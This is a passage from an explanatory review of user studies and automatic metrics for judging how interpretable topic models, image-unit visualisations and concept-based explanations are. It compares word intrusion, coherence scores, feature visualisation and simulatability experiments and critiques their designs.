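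Even the comparison within LDA doesn't fully isolate the effect of the word lists. The intruder came from the top 20 words of another topic, so a new ranking changed the possible intruders as well as the lists. A word exclusive to another topic is easier to spot than a frequent word like "year", which is hard to spot in almost any list. Some of the improvement in small models may therefore come from easier intruders.

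Airoldi and Bischof also had people rate the lists for coherence from 1 to 3, a task with no intruder. The two LDA rankings received indistinguishable ratings for most model sizes, and with 100 topics the FREX lists received the lowest ratings, averaging below 2. Together, the results offer only limited support for the idea that choosing better words makes the same topics easier to understand.

### Replacing people with coherence scores

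Researchers also looked for an automatic substitute for these tests. The most common one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how often two top words occur near each other in a large reference collection of text:

NPMI(wᵢ, wⱼ) = log[P(wᵢ, wⱼ) / (P(wᵢ) P(wⱼ))] / −log P(wᵢ, wⱼ)

The probabilities usually come from counting words in a sliding window of ten words. If two words each appear in 1% of windows and appear together in 0.5%, their NPMI is about 0.74. If they appear together only as often as expected by chance, their NPMI is 0. A topic's coherence combines the values for all pairs of its top words.

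Early experiments found that NPMI correlated with human judgements of topics from older models such as LDA. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 40 papers on newer topic models that use neural networks. All 40 claimed better coherence than earlier models, and none included a systematic human evaluation. About three quarters of the papers that calculated coherence didn't explicitly name their reference collection, although the choice affects how well the score matches human judgement.

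Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing human tests. They compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. They had at least 15 people judge each topic because they had calculated that eight, as in the 2009 experiment, was too few to detect differences reliably.

D-VAE clearly had the best NPMI score, and LDA came second. In the human tests, D-VAE did better on word intrusion, but LDA did better when people rated how related the words were, and the differences were smaller than expected from the NPMI scores. Across individual topics, the correlation between automatic and human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48, depending on the metric, the texts and the human task.

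Developers use these metrics to decide whether one model is better than another, so Hoyle and colleagues also estimated how often such decisions would be wrong. They repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics and treated each set as one model's output. Of the pairs that differed significantly on an automatic metric, 19% to 48% showed no corresponding difference in people's scores.

Unfamiliar words account for part of the disagreement. People knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for LDA and ETM, but in only 70% for D-VAE. One D-VAE topic consisted of abbreviations from financial reports, such as "qtr", "nyse" and "outst". It had a high NPMI of 0.56 because the abbreviations often appear together, but its average rating was only 1.6 out of 3. Excluding people who didn't know the words improved D-VAE's human scores, but the automatic metrics still exaggerated the differences between models.

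A topic can get a low precision score on the word intrusion test because a list of words is a poor way to present it, not because it is meaningless. For example, only 23% of people found the intruder for an LDA topic with the words "bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market, listed, kitchen, broker, weeks", yet the topic describes something real, the newspaper's property listings. A reader who saw a few of those listings would probably understand the topic immediately.

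Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, found an even sharper disagreement in a specialised field. They trained six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students each answered 330 word intrusion items, with four topic words and one intruder per item.

The automatic coherence metric was C_V, which compares the contexts in which a topic's words appear. Top2Vec had the highest coherence, between 0.72 and 0.80 depending on the number of topics, but students found its intruders only 69% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence, between 0.52 and 0.62, but the highest success rate, at 90%. A developer who relied on C_V would therefore have picked Top2Vec, even though students found its topics the hardest to read.

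The confidence intervals were wide, so the exact order of the six models is uncertain. Prouteau and colleagues also found that students did slightly worse when the intruder was similar in meaning to the topic words. Adjusting for this lowered BERTopic's result by 1.35 percentage points but didn't change the ranking.

In a new test called topic word mixing, five other students saw eight words and judged whether they came from one topic or two. Top2Vec did best. Its topics shared almost no top words, so students could tell them apart, even though they often couldn't say which word didn't belong in a topic. A reader needs both abilities to use an explanation with several concepts.

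### From word lists to images

Researchers have since adapted these tests to concepts inside neural networks. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, built an image classifier called LCBM that learns its own concepts during training, without labels. They compared its concepts with those of an earlier model, BotCL, in a study with 72 people. Each person answered 18 questions, half about each model, in three tasks:

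- Find the intruder among five images, four of which represent the same concept.
- Look at four images of a concept and choose another image that matches them. The wrong options represent other concepts from the same model.
- Name the concept shown in a set of images in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

People did better with LCBM's concepts: their accuracy was up to 25% higher for finding the intruder and up to 64% higher for choosing the matching image. De Santis and colleagues also used a language model to score how similar the names were in meaning, and LCBM's scores were up to 0.35 higher.

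Agreement on a name is useful evidence because nobody has to decide the correct name in advance. But people can agree on a name that is too vague. If they call every concept "animal", they agree perfectly, but the names are useless for telling concepts apart.

Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, measured both agreement and distinctness. ConEx explains an image classifier by highlighting where concepts such as "yellow beak" appear in a photograph. In a study with 58 people, Elisha and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods, ACE and MCD. People saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five options, all from the same class. The study also compared the descriptions that people gave:

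| Method | Chose the matching concept | Similarity of descriptions within a concept | Overlap score (lower means more distinct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| MCD | 34% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ACE | 58% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

MCD's results show why one score isn't enough. Its descriptions agreed slightly more than ACE's, though the difference was not statistically significant. But they were the least distinct, and people chose the matching concept only 34% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

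ConEx had an advantage in naming because its concepts begin as words. A language model lists visual attributes of each class, and an image tool then looks for those attributes in photographs. ACE instead groups similar pieces of images, and a group may not correspond to a familiar word. The higher agreement for ConEx may therefore reflect where its concepts came from more than how well people understand the classifier. Elisha and colleagues test separately, without human participants, whether the classifier relies on the concepts.

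### Why a clear concept may not help with prediction

Suppose a researcher ran the word intrusion test on concept 14 from the occupation classifier and added "lawyer" to "patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india". Almost everyone would find the intruder, and most people would give the concept a similar name. But none of them would learn that the concept pushes the classifier towards "dentist". The results would be the same if it pushed the classifier towards "attorney" or had no effect, because the test uses only the words.

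Choosing a matching image is closer to prediction, since people have to recognise a concept in an image they haven't seen. This resembles the first step of simulation, working out which concepts are active. However, neither De Santis and colleagues nor Elisha and colleagues asked people to take the next step and predict the classifier's output, as researchers do in simulatability studies.

People can also answer an intrusion question correctly without knowing what the concept is. In one example from De Santis and colleagues, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. One person might conclude that the concept excludes birds, and another that it excludes black animals. Both would pick the correct intruder, but they would disagree about whether a photograph of a black dog activates the concept.

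The images that activate a concept most strongly can also suggest a misleading name for it. For one LCBM concept, these images show animals on light backgrounds, so "animals on a light background" would be a reasonable name that people might well agree on. But the concept also appears in the explanation of a truck photograph, where it responds to the pale sky. Someone who trusted the name would not expect the concept to be active there, let alone to contribute to the classification.

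Knowing the correct name for a concept doesn't tell a person how LCBM uses it. LCBM scores a class by summing the weights of the active concepts, but a neural network sets those weights separately for each image. A person could recognise the light background in every new photograph and still not know how much it counts for or against "truck".

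## One image feature shown in two ways

Airoldi and Bischof could not fully isolate the effect of a topic's word list, because the intruders changed along with it. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran a cleaner comparison in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They displayed individual units of an image classifier in two ways and tested how well people could predict what activates each unit. People did better with ordinary photographs than with images designed to explain the unit.

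### Two displays of the same unit

The classifier was Inception V1, a convolutional neural network (CNN). Each layer of a CNN produces many feature maps, which are grids of activations showing how strongly a pattern is present at each position in the image. Borowski and colleagues average a grid to get one number for an image x:

z(x) = average of aᵢⱼ(x) over all positions i, j

They skip concept extraction and treat each feature map, or unit, as a concept, with z as its value.

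The synthetic display uses the version of feature visualisation that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. An algorithm adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make z as large as possible. Without constraints the result looks like noise, so developers add rules that favour more natural-looking images. Supporters of the method had argued that synthetic images can show more precisely what a unit responds to because they don't have to look like real photographs.

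The natural display shows the photographs with the highest z out of 50,000 from ImageNet, a standard image collection. Borowski and colleagues included it only as a simple baseline.

In each trial, a person saw reference images at the sides of the screen and two new photographs in the middle. One photograph activated the unit strongly, and the other produced one of the lowest activations in the collection. The person chose the one they expected to activate the unit strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

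Ten people familiar with CNNs took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. Inception V1 has nine blocks of layers with four branches each, and Borowski and colleagues drew one unit at random from every branch. They added nine units that they or Olah and colleagues had picked as easy to interpret. Everyone did the task with natural references, with synthetic references, and with no references as a baseline. With references, people saw nine images that activated the unit most and nine that activated it least. The test photographs came from the same pool in all three conditions.

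The second experiment had 10 experts and 13 lay people, and used 80 units chosen at random from five of the nine blocks. It varied whether people saw one or nine reference images, and whether they also saw images that activated the unit least. To keep the task simple for lay people, the experimenter described the images that activated the unit most as the "favorite images" of a computer program.

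Both experiments included catch trials, in which one of the two test photographs was a copy of a reference image. People missed 2 of 180 in the first experiment and 13 of 736 in the second, so inattention explains few of their errors.

### How well people predicted activations

In the first experiment, people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without references they were close to chance, so they learned something about the units from both kinds of image. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

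| Experiment and references | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| First: nine strongest and nine weakest | 92% | 82% |
| Second: nine strongest and nine weakest | 91% | 72% |
| Second: one strongest | 73% | about 65% |

The second experiment confirmed the advantage of photographs and showed that the number of reference images also matters. Going from one image to the full set raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for photographs but only by about 7 for synthetic images. Some participants said the images that activated the unit least were crucial because they helped them rule out the wrong photograph. A correct answer may therefore mean that a person recognised what leaves the unit inactive, without knowing what activates it.

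Experts and lay people did not differ significantly, and both did better with photographs. Accuracy was slightly higher for hand-picked units than for random ones, but the difference was significant only when Borowski and colleagues combined the two displays (p = 0.035). They conclude that any effect of hand-picking is small, although nine hand-picked units are not many to judge from.

The averages hide large differences between units. For one unit, four of the ten people answered correctly with synthetic images, while nine did with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. Ten answers per unit are too few for firm conclusions, but they suggest that the better display depends on the unit. The difficult cases often had reference images that varied widely or no pattern that matched a familiar concept.

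Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to understand how networks handle natural images. That justifies the test as a practical comparison, but it doesn't prove that photographs represent the unit's pattern more accurately, since they may just be easier to compare with other photographs.

Researchers still use similar tasks, though not always to compare displays. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), separate groups of participants match sets of photographs that excite the same unit, for four differently trained networks. The study varies the units but uses only one type of display, so it can't show whether another display would have made a difficult unit clear.

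### Why concept-space metrics can't detect the difference

As with swapped word lists, every concept-space metric gives the two displays the same score, because the network, the unit and its activations don't change. Scoring the reference images themselves by how strongly they excite the unit would favour the less helpful display, since the synthetic images produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs. Borowski and colleagues also tried stopping the optimisation once a synthetic image reached the activation level of the photographs, but the resulting images had much less colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

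### Liking a display and learning from it

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, distinguishes subjective from objective understanding. Questionnaires measure subjective understanding by asking people how well they think they understand a model. To measure objective understanding, researchers need a task with right and wrong answers, such as predicting an output.

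Borowski and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence. Before the main task, people used a slider from −100 to +100 to rate how intuitively the synthetic images explained the photographs that excite the same unit. The ratings varied greatly between people and were neutral on average, even though all three units were hand-picked for being interpretable. In the second experiment, people rated the images again after the task, and the average rose significantly for only one unit.

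People who used the synthetic images were right 82% of the time in the first experiment, although these ratings alone might suggest that the images explained little. Four participants said their first gut feeling was more reliable, which suggests that people can use a display without being able to say what it shows. Borowski and colleagues did not collect the same ratings for photographs, so they can't say which display people found more intuitive.

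People can also prefer an explanation that helps them less. In *Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024), users rated explanations highest for efficiency, effectiveness and persuasiveness when the explanations compared a recommendation with items the users had consumed before. Other styles of explanation did better on objective measures of the same three qualities.

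Ratings sometimes follow performance. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) found that people rated explanations as harder to use when they took longer to answer, but the trends in accuracy were less clear. The link with time might have another cause, since the participants were online workers who earned more per hour if they finished quickly.

### Highlighting part of a photograph

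Even well-chosen photographs leave people to guess which part of each one matters. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) built an image classifier that bases its decisions on SAE concepts. Its design lets them calculate how much each pixel contributes to a concept's activation, so they can highlight the relevant region.

The user study used 100 concepts sampled from an early layer and 100 from a late one. Each concept was shown as the ten photographs that activated it most, with highlighted regions in one version and without them in the other. The 38 participants rated how interpretable and consistent each concept was, from 1 to 5, and nobody saw both versions of the same concept.

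Highlighting raised the ratings on average, and by about 0.5 points for early-layer concepts. These concepts are often simple visual patterns that are easy to overlook among the objects in a photograph. For a concept that responds to upward-facing curves, the average rating rose by 2.5 points.

However, the size of the benefit is uncertain. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues plotted this comparison only for concepts whose average rating without highlighting was 2.5 or less. With 38 people in ten groups, each version received only about four ratings, so some concepts probably scored low by chance. Those concepts would tend to get higher ratings from a new group of people even if the display stayed the same.

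The study also didn't test whether people understood the concepts correctly. In one example from its instructions, a set of photographs suggests the concept "black", but the highlighting covers only part of the black areas, so that interpretation must be wrong. A person who saw the photographs without highlighting might confidently give the concept a high rating, then lower it after seeing the highlighting because they had learned that their interpretation was wrong.

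Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also propose an automatic measure, the C²-score, which checks whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. A separate vision model, DINOv2, represents the highlighted region of each image I as a list of numbers, E(I). The score then compares pairs of images:

consistency = Σ S(I) S(J) cos(E(I), E(J)), summed over pairs of different images I and J

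S(I) is the image's share of the concept's total activation. The final score is the average consistency over all concepts minus the value for a concept with random highlighting. For late-layer concepts, consistency correlated positively with each of the 38 participants' ratings, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 participants. But each concept has one value regardless of whether people see the highlighting, so the measure can't detect the effect that the user study was designed to find.

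### Improving the synthetic images

Other researchers have kept synthetic images and tried to make them clearer. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image to resemble real images that excite the unit, rather than to maximise the unit's activation. It does this by matching the distribution of activations across several layers, which discourages the repetitive patterns and odd colours that make many synthetic images hard to interpret.

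They asked 58 people to do three things:

- Rate from 1 to 5 how well a synthetic image matches a class name.
- Rate how well it matches pieces of photographs that strongly excite a unit inside the network.
- Describe an image in a word or short phrase, without being told what it represents.

In both rating tasks, VITAL received scores of 4 or 5 about ten times as often as the other methods. The second task favoured it somewhat, because people judged the images against the same kind of photographs that VITAL imitates. The descriptions are better evidence of learning, since each could be compared with the correct class name. VITAL's descriptions were closer in meaning to the correct names, as measured by a language model, with a median similarity more than 0.2 above those of the other methods. However, this task covered only the network's output classes, and units inside the network have no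 official names to compare with.

Görgün and colleagues measured accuracy in a separate study with 42 people. They used the protocol from *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), which asks people to predict how covering part of an image changes a unit's activation. A person has to know which part of the image activates the unit, not just recognise a similar photograph. In the original study, people were right 68% of the time when shown the synthetic images of Olah and colleagues, compared with 60% when shown no display. Other displays helped about as much as the synthetic images.

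For nine units inside the network, people in the newer study were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with a recent method called MACO and 87.3% with a version of Olah and colleagues' method. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case VITAL's lead over MACO would be only eight answers. The 87.3% is far above the 68% in the original study, so the choice of network, units and images can affect accuracy more than the choice of display.

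For output classes, VITAL and an earlier method, DeepInversion, both reached 100%, although the 58 people in the other study rated VITAL's images much higher. This test may have been too easy to reveal a difference in understanding, or people may have liked VITAL's images more without learning more from them. Neither study tested photographs, the simple baseline that beat synthetic images in 2020, so we don't know whether VITAL's images are more helpful than photographs.

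### From one unit to the model's decision

Borowski and colleagues tested an easy version of the first step of simulation, working out which concepts are active. They chose test photographs from opposite ends of a unit's activation range to find out how well people could do under the best conditions. People didn't have to judge a photograph on its own, or one that activated the unit moderately. Tests that ask a reader to predict a text feature's activation from a written label also cover only this first step.

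As with word intrusion, people could answer every question correctly without learning which class a unit supports or whether it affects the output. Borowski and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that easily understood units are less important to a network, so good results on single units may be of little help in understanding the network's decisions.

FaCT can provide some of the missing information. When the classifier mistook a photograph of basketball for volleyball, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues calculated how much each concept contributed to both classes. Concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs supported both, which helps explain the error. But participants in their user study rated concepts without seeing these contributions and were not asked to predict the classifier's label.

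## Two questions put to people: do explanations help, and how many concepts can they use

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people to predict a classifier's labels, a task missing from the studies of single units. Explanations helped in two of their three scenarios, and the most faithful explanations weren't the most helpful. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked how many concepts a person can use at once. They proposed a limit of 32, but gave little evidence for that exact number.

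### Learning to predict a classifier

In the study by Colin and colleagues, each person went through three rounds of training and testing. During training, they saw five images, each with the classifier's label. A baseline group saw only this, while other groups also saw an explanation of each label. A control group saw maps that highlight eye-catching parts of an image but don't depend on the classifier, to account for the possibility that any extra picture makes people pay closer attention.

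In the test, everyone saw seven new images without explanations and predicted the classifier's labels. The five training examples stayed available, so people didn't have to memorise them. Nobody saw the true labels, because the aim was to predict what the classifier would do, including its mistakes.

Colin and colleagues excluded anyone who failed a practice task, a quiz on the instructions or a test question that repeated a training image. This left 723 people across the three scenarios, about 30 per condition.

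The researchers withheld explanations during the test to prevent label leakage. For example, an explanation might put a red border around every image the classifier labels "wolf" and a blue border around every "husky". Someone who saw the borders during the test would get every prediction right without learning anything about the classifier. If the borders appear only during training, they are useless, because people already know the labels then. Withholding explanations during the test therefore means that an explanation can raise the score only if people learn something from it that applies to new images.

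Hase and Bansal had also withheld explanations, but they tested the same people first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Colin and colleagues avoid this by assigning each person to a single condition. They then compare groups with a score called utility:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without explanations

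Accuracy here means agreement with the classifier. A utility of 1 means the explanations made no difference, and 1.2 means people predicted correctly 20% more often with them. The overall score combines the three rounds.

Because utility is a ratio, its maximum depends on how well people do without explanations. In one scenario the baseline group was right about 62% of the time, so perfect predictions would give a utility of about 1.6. In another, baseline accuracy was about 75%, which limits utility to about 1.3. The score is therefore better for comparing methods within a scenario than across scenarios.

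### Which explanations helped

All six methods in the study were attribution methods, which produce maps of important pixels, and none used concepts. Grad-CAM highlights broad regions using a late layer of the network. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the output changes. The other four use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

Colin and colleagues chose scenarios that represent different reasons for wanting an explanation:

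- Detecting a bias. A classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
- Learning an unfamiliar strategy. A classifier separated leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, apparently using the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- Understanding mistakes. A classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the scenarios with animals, the classifier had mislabelled half of the images people saw, so someone who simply named the right animal would match the classifier only 50% of the time. The leaf scenario had no such safeguard, since Colin and colleagues didn't expect participants to know botany.

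The table gives the utility of each method. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
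| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM helped people quickly in the husky scenario. After only five training images, people who had seen its maps predicted 77.6% of labels correctly, compared with 55.7% for the baseline group. But only SmoothGrad helped significantly in both of the first two scenarios, and no method helped in the fox scenario.

Saliency was among the worst methods for huskies and among the best for leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant feature matters. A coarse map shows a large background well but blurs thin leaf veins. A noisy pixel-by-pixel map, like those saliency produces, breaks the background into fragments.

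Colin and colleagues also conclude from the control maps that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their results support this only weakly, since the control group did slightly worse than the baseline in two scenarios and slightly better in the third.

### Faithful maps weren't more useful

Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with Deletion, a metric that removes the most important pixels according to the map and records how far the class score falls. Across methods, Deletion scores had a weak and possibly negative relationship with utility. In the two scenarios where explanations helped, the least useful methods had some of the best Deletion scores. Two other faithfulness metrics predicted utility no better.

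The result shows that a developer who chose a method by these metrics could easily have picked one that helped people less. But six methods per scenario are too few to establish that faithfulness makes explanations less useful. The metric may also be flawed, because deleting pixels, like deleting a concept, can produce inputs the network would never normally encounter.

The complexity of the maps didn't explain the results either. Colin and colleagues estimated complexity by how well each map compressed as a JPEG. Simpler maps were more useful in the husky scenario, but the pattern was unclear for leaves, and complexity couldn't explain the failure with foxes.

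Colin and colleagues favour the explanation that attribution maps show people where to look but not what to look for. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, a person still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their length, shape or colour. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Similarity was high in the fox scenario, at 0.378 or above for every method, and usually lower in the other scenarios.

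Integrated Gradients maps helped people significantly on leaves, even though their similarity was 0.411, higher than for any method on foxes. This exception counts against a simple similarity threshold above which attribution stops helping, though similar-looking regions may still make it less useful.

These findings give a reason to try concepts, but they don't show that concepts would have helped with the foxes. The test needs only inputs, outputs and some form of explanation, so it applies to concepts with little change. Poché and colleagues later adapted it to evaluate concept explanations in *ConSim*.

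### Metrics for counterfactual explanations

The gap between metrics and people extends beyond heatmaps. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) studies counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the output. For a classifier that labels a mushroom poisonous, the explanation might be that it would have labeled the mushroom edible if the smell had been different.

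Liedeker and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 such explanations, drawn from datasets about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. Each explanation received about 24 sets of ratings for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. They averaged these into one quality score and compared it with seven automatic metrics, including how many features the explanation changes and how far the changed example is from real data.

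Across all 85 explanations, six of the seven metrics had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 with the quality score. The seventh, the trust score, had a correlation of 0.31. It measures how much closer the changed example is to its new class than to any other class.

Results also varied between datasets. Several metrics correlated negatively with ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity, and none correlated significantly for heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues interpret this as a preference for small changes in the mushroom dataset and richer explanations in the obesity dataset. But their rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, the correlations would support the opposite interpretation.

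Combining metrics didn't solve the problem. Liedeker and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict ratings from every combination of the seven metrics. On explanations the models hadn't seen, even the best kind did worse on average than always guessing the mean rating.

The study had just 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more within a dataset. The study is good evidence against using these metrics in place of people's ratings, but weaker evidence about understanding, because participants didn't have to predict what a model would do. One of the five questions asked whether the model's prediction was accurate, which isn't a property of the explanation.

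### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues did ask about concepts. Their task model was a network that classified photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and hockey arenas. The explanation for each class was a list of concepts with positive or negative weights. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom", a coffee table subtracts 1.5 and sky adds 1.3, so a photograph with all three would score 4.0.

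Ramaswamy and colleagues got these weights by fitting a separate formula to approximate the network's outputs from the objects people had labelled in each photograph. The formula doesn't use the network's activations. They wanted to test this form of explanation, which several concept-based methods share, rather than any particular method.

Of the 125 participants, 100 saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked each concept as present or absent. The interface used their answers to update the scores for four possible classes, and the participants then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. The other 25 saw no concepts, only ten example photographs for each class.

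| Explanation | People | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 25 | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer overall but spent less time on each one, about 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with 8. They also missed a larger share of the concepts that were in the photograph, but their accuracy hardly changed. Concepts had little or no advantage over example photographs, which took less time. Individual scores had standard deviations above 22 percentage points in every group, so the small differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

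Also, the accuracy figures for concepts measure how often the network's class had the highest score given the concepts people marked, rather than how often people chose that class. For example, if someone missed the bed and "living room" scored highest, the answer counted as wrong whatever class they then selected. The group with example photographs had no such calculation, so the results for examples and concepts aren't quite comparable.

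The study also had no group without explanations. Random guessing among four classes would be right 25% of the time, but a person who sees a photograph of a bedroom can guess much better than that. The study therefore can't show whether either kind of explanation helped at all.

### Where the limit of 32 comes from

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people which explanation they would prefer. Bar charts showed how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts matched the network's output, so people could weigh accuracy against simplicity. Most chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts (28%, 33% and 21% of people), and only 6% chose 64. The recommended limit is based on these preferences and the decline in recognition.

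That supports using far fewer concepts than the hundreds in some existing methods, but it doesn't show that understanding fails at 32. Nobody tried to recognise 64 concepts. Recognition had already fallen at 16 concepts, while accuracy was about the same at 32 as at 8. The task with 32 concepts was also so long that Ramaswamy and colleagues cut the number of photographs from ten to five, which suggests that a comfortable number of concepts may be lower.

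The limit also comes from a demanding task, in which people judged every concept on the list. People might manage a larger concept space if they could ignore most of the list or saw only the concepts active in one input.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found two further problems that arise before anyone reads an explanation. One is the choice of probe dataset, the labelled images used to connect concepts to a network. For the same network and method, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one dataset, but "plaything" and "road" with another. Changing the dataset also gave about half of 123 neurons a very different label.

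The other problem is that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. "Bathroom", for example, was easier to learn than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub", so the network may not be recognising bathrooms by first recognising those objects. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the classifiers for concepts and for scenes learned from different images, but it is a reason to doubt explanations that look like common sense.

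### When the explanation stays on the screen

Colin and colleagues removed the explanation before the test, so to predict correctly, people had to have learned a rule that works on new inputs. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the explanation visible, so people only had to apply it to the input in front of them.

Letting people see the explanation during the test is often more realistic. A doctor can look at the explanation of a scan while deciding whether to accept the model's diagnosis. Withholding the explanation could also underrate it if it is clear in each case but people need more than 15 examples to learn a general rule from it. But when the explanation is visible, it is hard to rule out that people just read the answer off the screen.

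Ramaswamy and colleagues partly avoided this because their formula described each class rather than the particular photograph, so people had to work out for themselves which concepts were present. But the interface then did the arithmetic, and the study included only photographs for which the formula, given the correct concepts, agreed with the network. Anyone who recognised every concept would therefore reach the right class. The study tested only the first step of simulation, recognising concepts.

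Leakage is a greater concern in a test from *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduces ECO-Concept, a text classifier that learns its own concepts. During training, one language model summarises each concept and another uses the summary to highlight related words in new texts. The classifier is penalised if those words differ from the ones that activate the concept, which pushes it towards concepts that are easy to describe.

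Sun and colleagues compared ECO-Concept with Cockatiel, which uses NMF; the ConceptSHAP method of Yeh and colleagues; and ProtoTEx, which compares texts with learned prototypes. In an intruder test, people saw four texts with highlighted passages and tried to pick the one that represented a different concept. ECO-Concept had the best result on all seven datasets and received the highest ratings for qualities such as clarity and consistency. The intruder test and ratings involved 42 people.

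Another 24 people took part in forward simulation on beer reviews, which the classifiers label positive or negative, and on news articles, which they sort into four topics. People first classified each text themselves, then saw an explanation and predicted the model's output:

| Method | Beer: found the intruder | Beer: predicted the output | News: found the intruder | News: predicted the output |
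|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | 80.8% | – | 70.8% |
| ECO-Concept | 75.0% | 98.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Cockatiel | 63.3% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 50.0% | 95.0% | 75.0% | 78.3% |
| ConceptSHAP | 48.3% | 83.3% | 68.3% | 78.3% |

The explanations clearly brought people's answers closer to the model's outputs. But they also showed how much each concept contributed to each class, so people could choose the class with the largest contributions without considering what the concepts meant. ProtoTEx's results on beer reviews are consistent with this, since people found its intruders only half the time but predicted the output correctly 95% of the time.

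The baseline also makes the improvement look larger. Without explanations, people classified each text themselves and weren't predicting the model's mistakes. Sun and colleagues selected texts on which each model was 80% to 90% accurate, so even someone who classified every text correctly would have matched the model only 80% to 90% of the time. People also answered the question that came with an explanation after they had read and classified the same text.

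The differences between methods are small. The results are consistent with 60 answers per method on each dataset, which would make ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel one answer for beer reviews and two for news. The methods also don't all explain the same classifier, so some of the differences may come from how predictable each classifier is.

People's confidence did not rise with their accuracy. On beer reviews, their average confidence was 4.52 without explanations and 4.45 with ECO-Concept, although their answers matched the model's far more often with ECO-Concept. With Cockatiel, average confidence fell to 4.13.

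### Correcting a model's concepts

In simulatability tests, people predict a model's output, but people often use explanations to make their own decisions. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this use in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, with the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues. Koh and colleagues had found that such a model becomes more accurate when a program replaces its wrong concept values with the right ones. Furby and colleagues let people make the changes.

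In one study, 12 dermatology experts diagnosed skin conditions from ten photographs. In the other, 104 people, most of them university staff or students, played Blackjack with suggestions from a model. Some players saw only the suggested move. Others also saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, and some of that group could use sliders to change the concepts and see whether the suggestion changed. The model was about 99% accurate for half the players and about 81% accurate for the other half.

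Seeing concepts helped the Blackjack players. With the accurate model, players who saw concepts chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only suggestions. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. The overall improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.042), though the groups averaged only 13 people.

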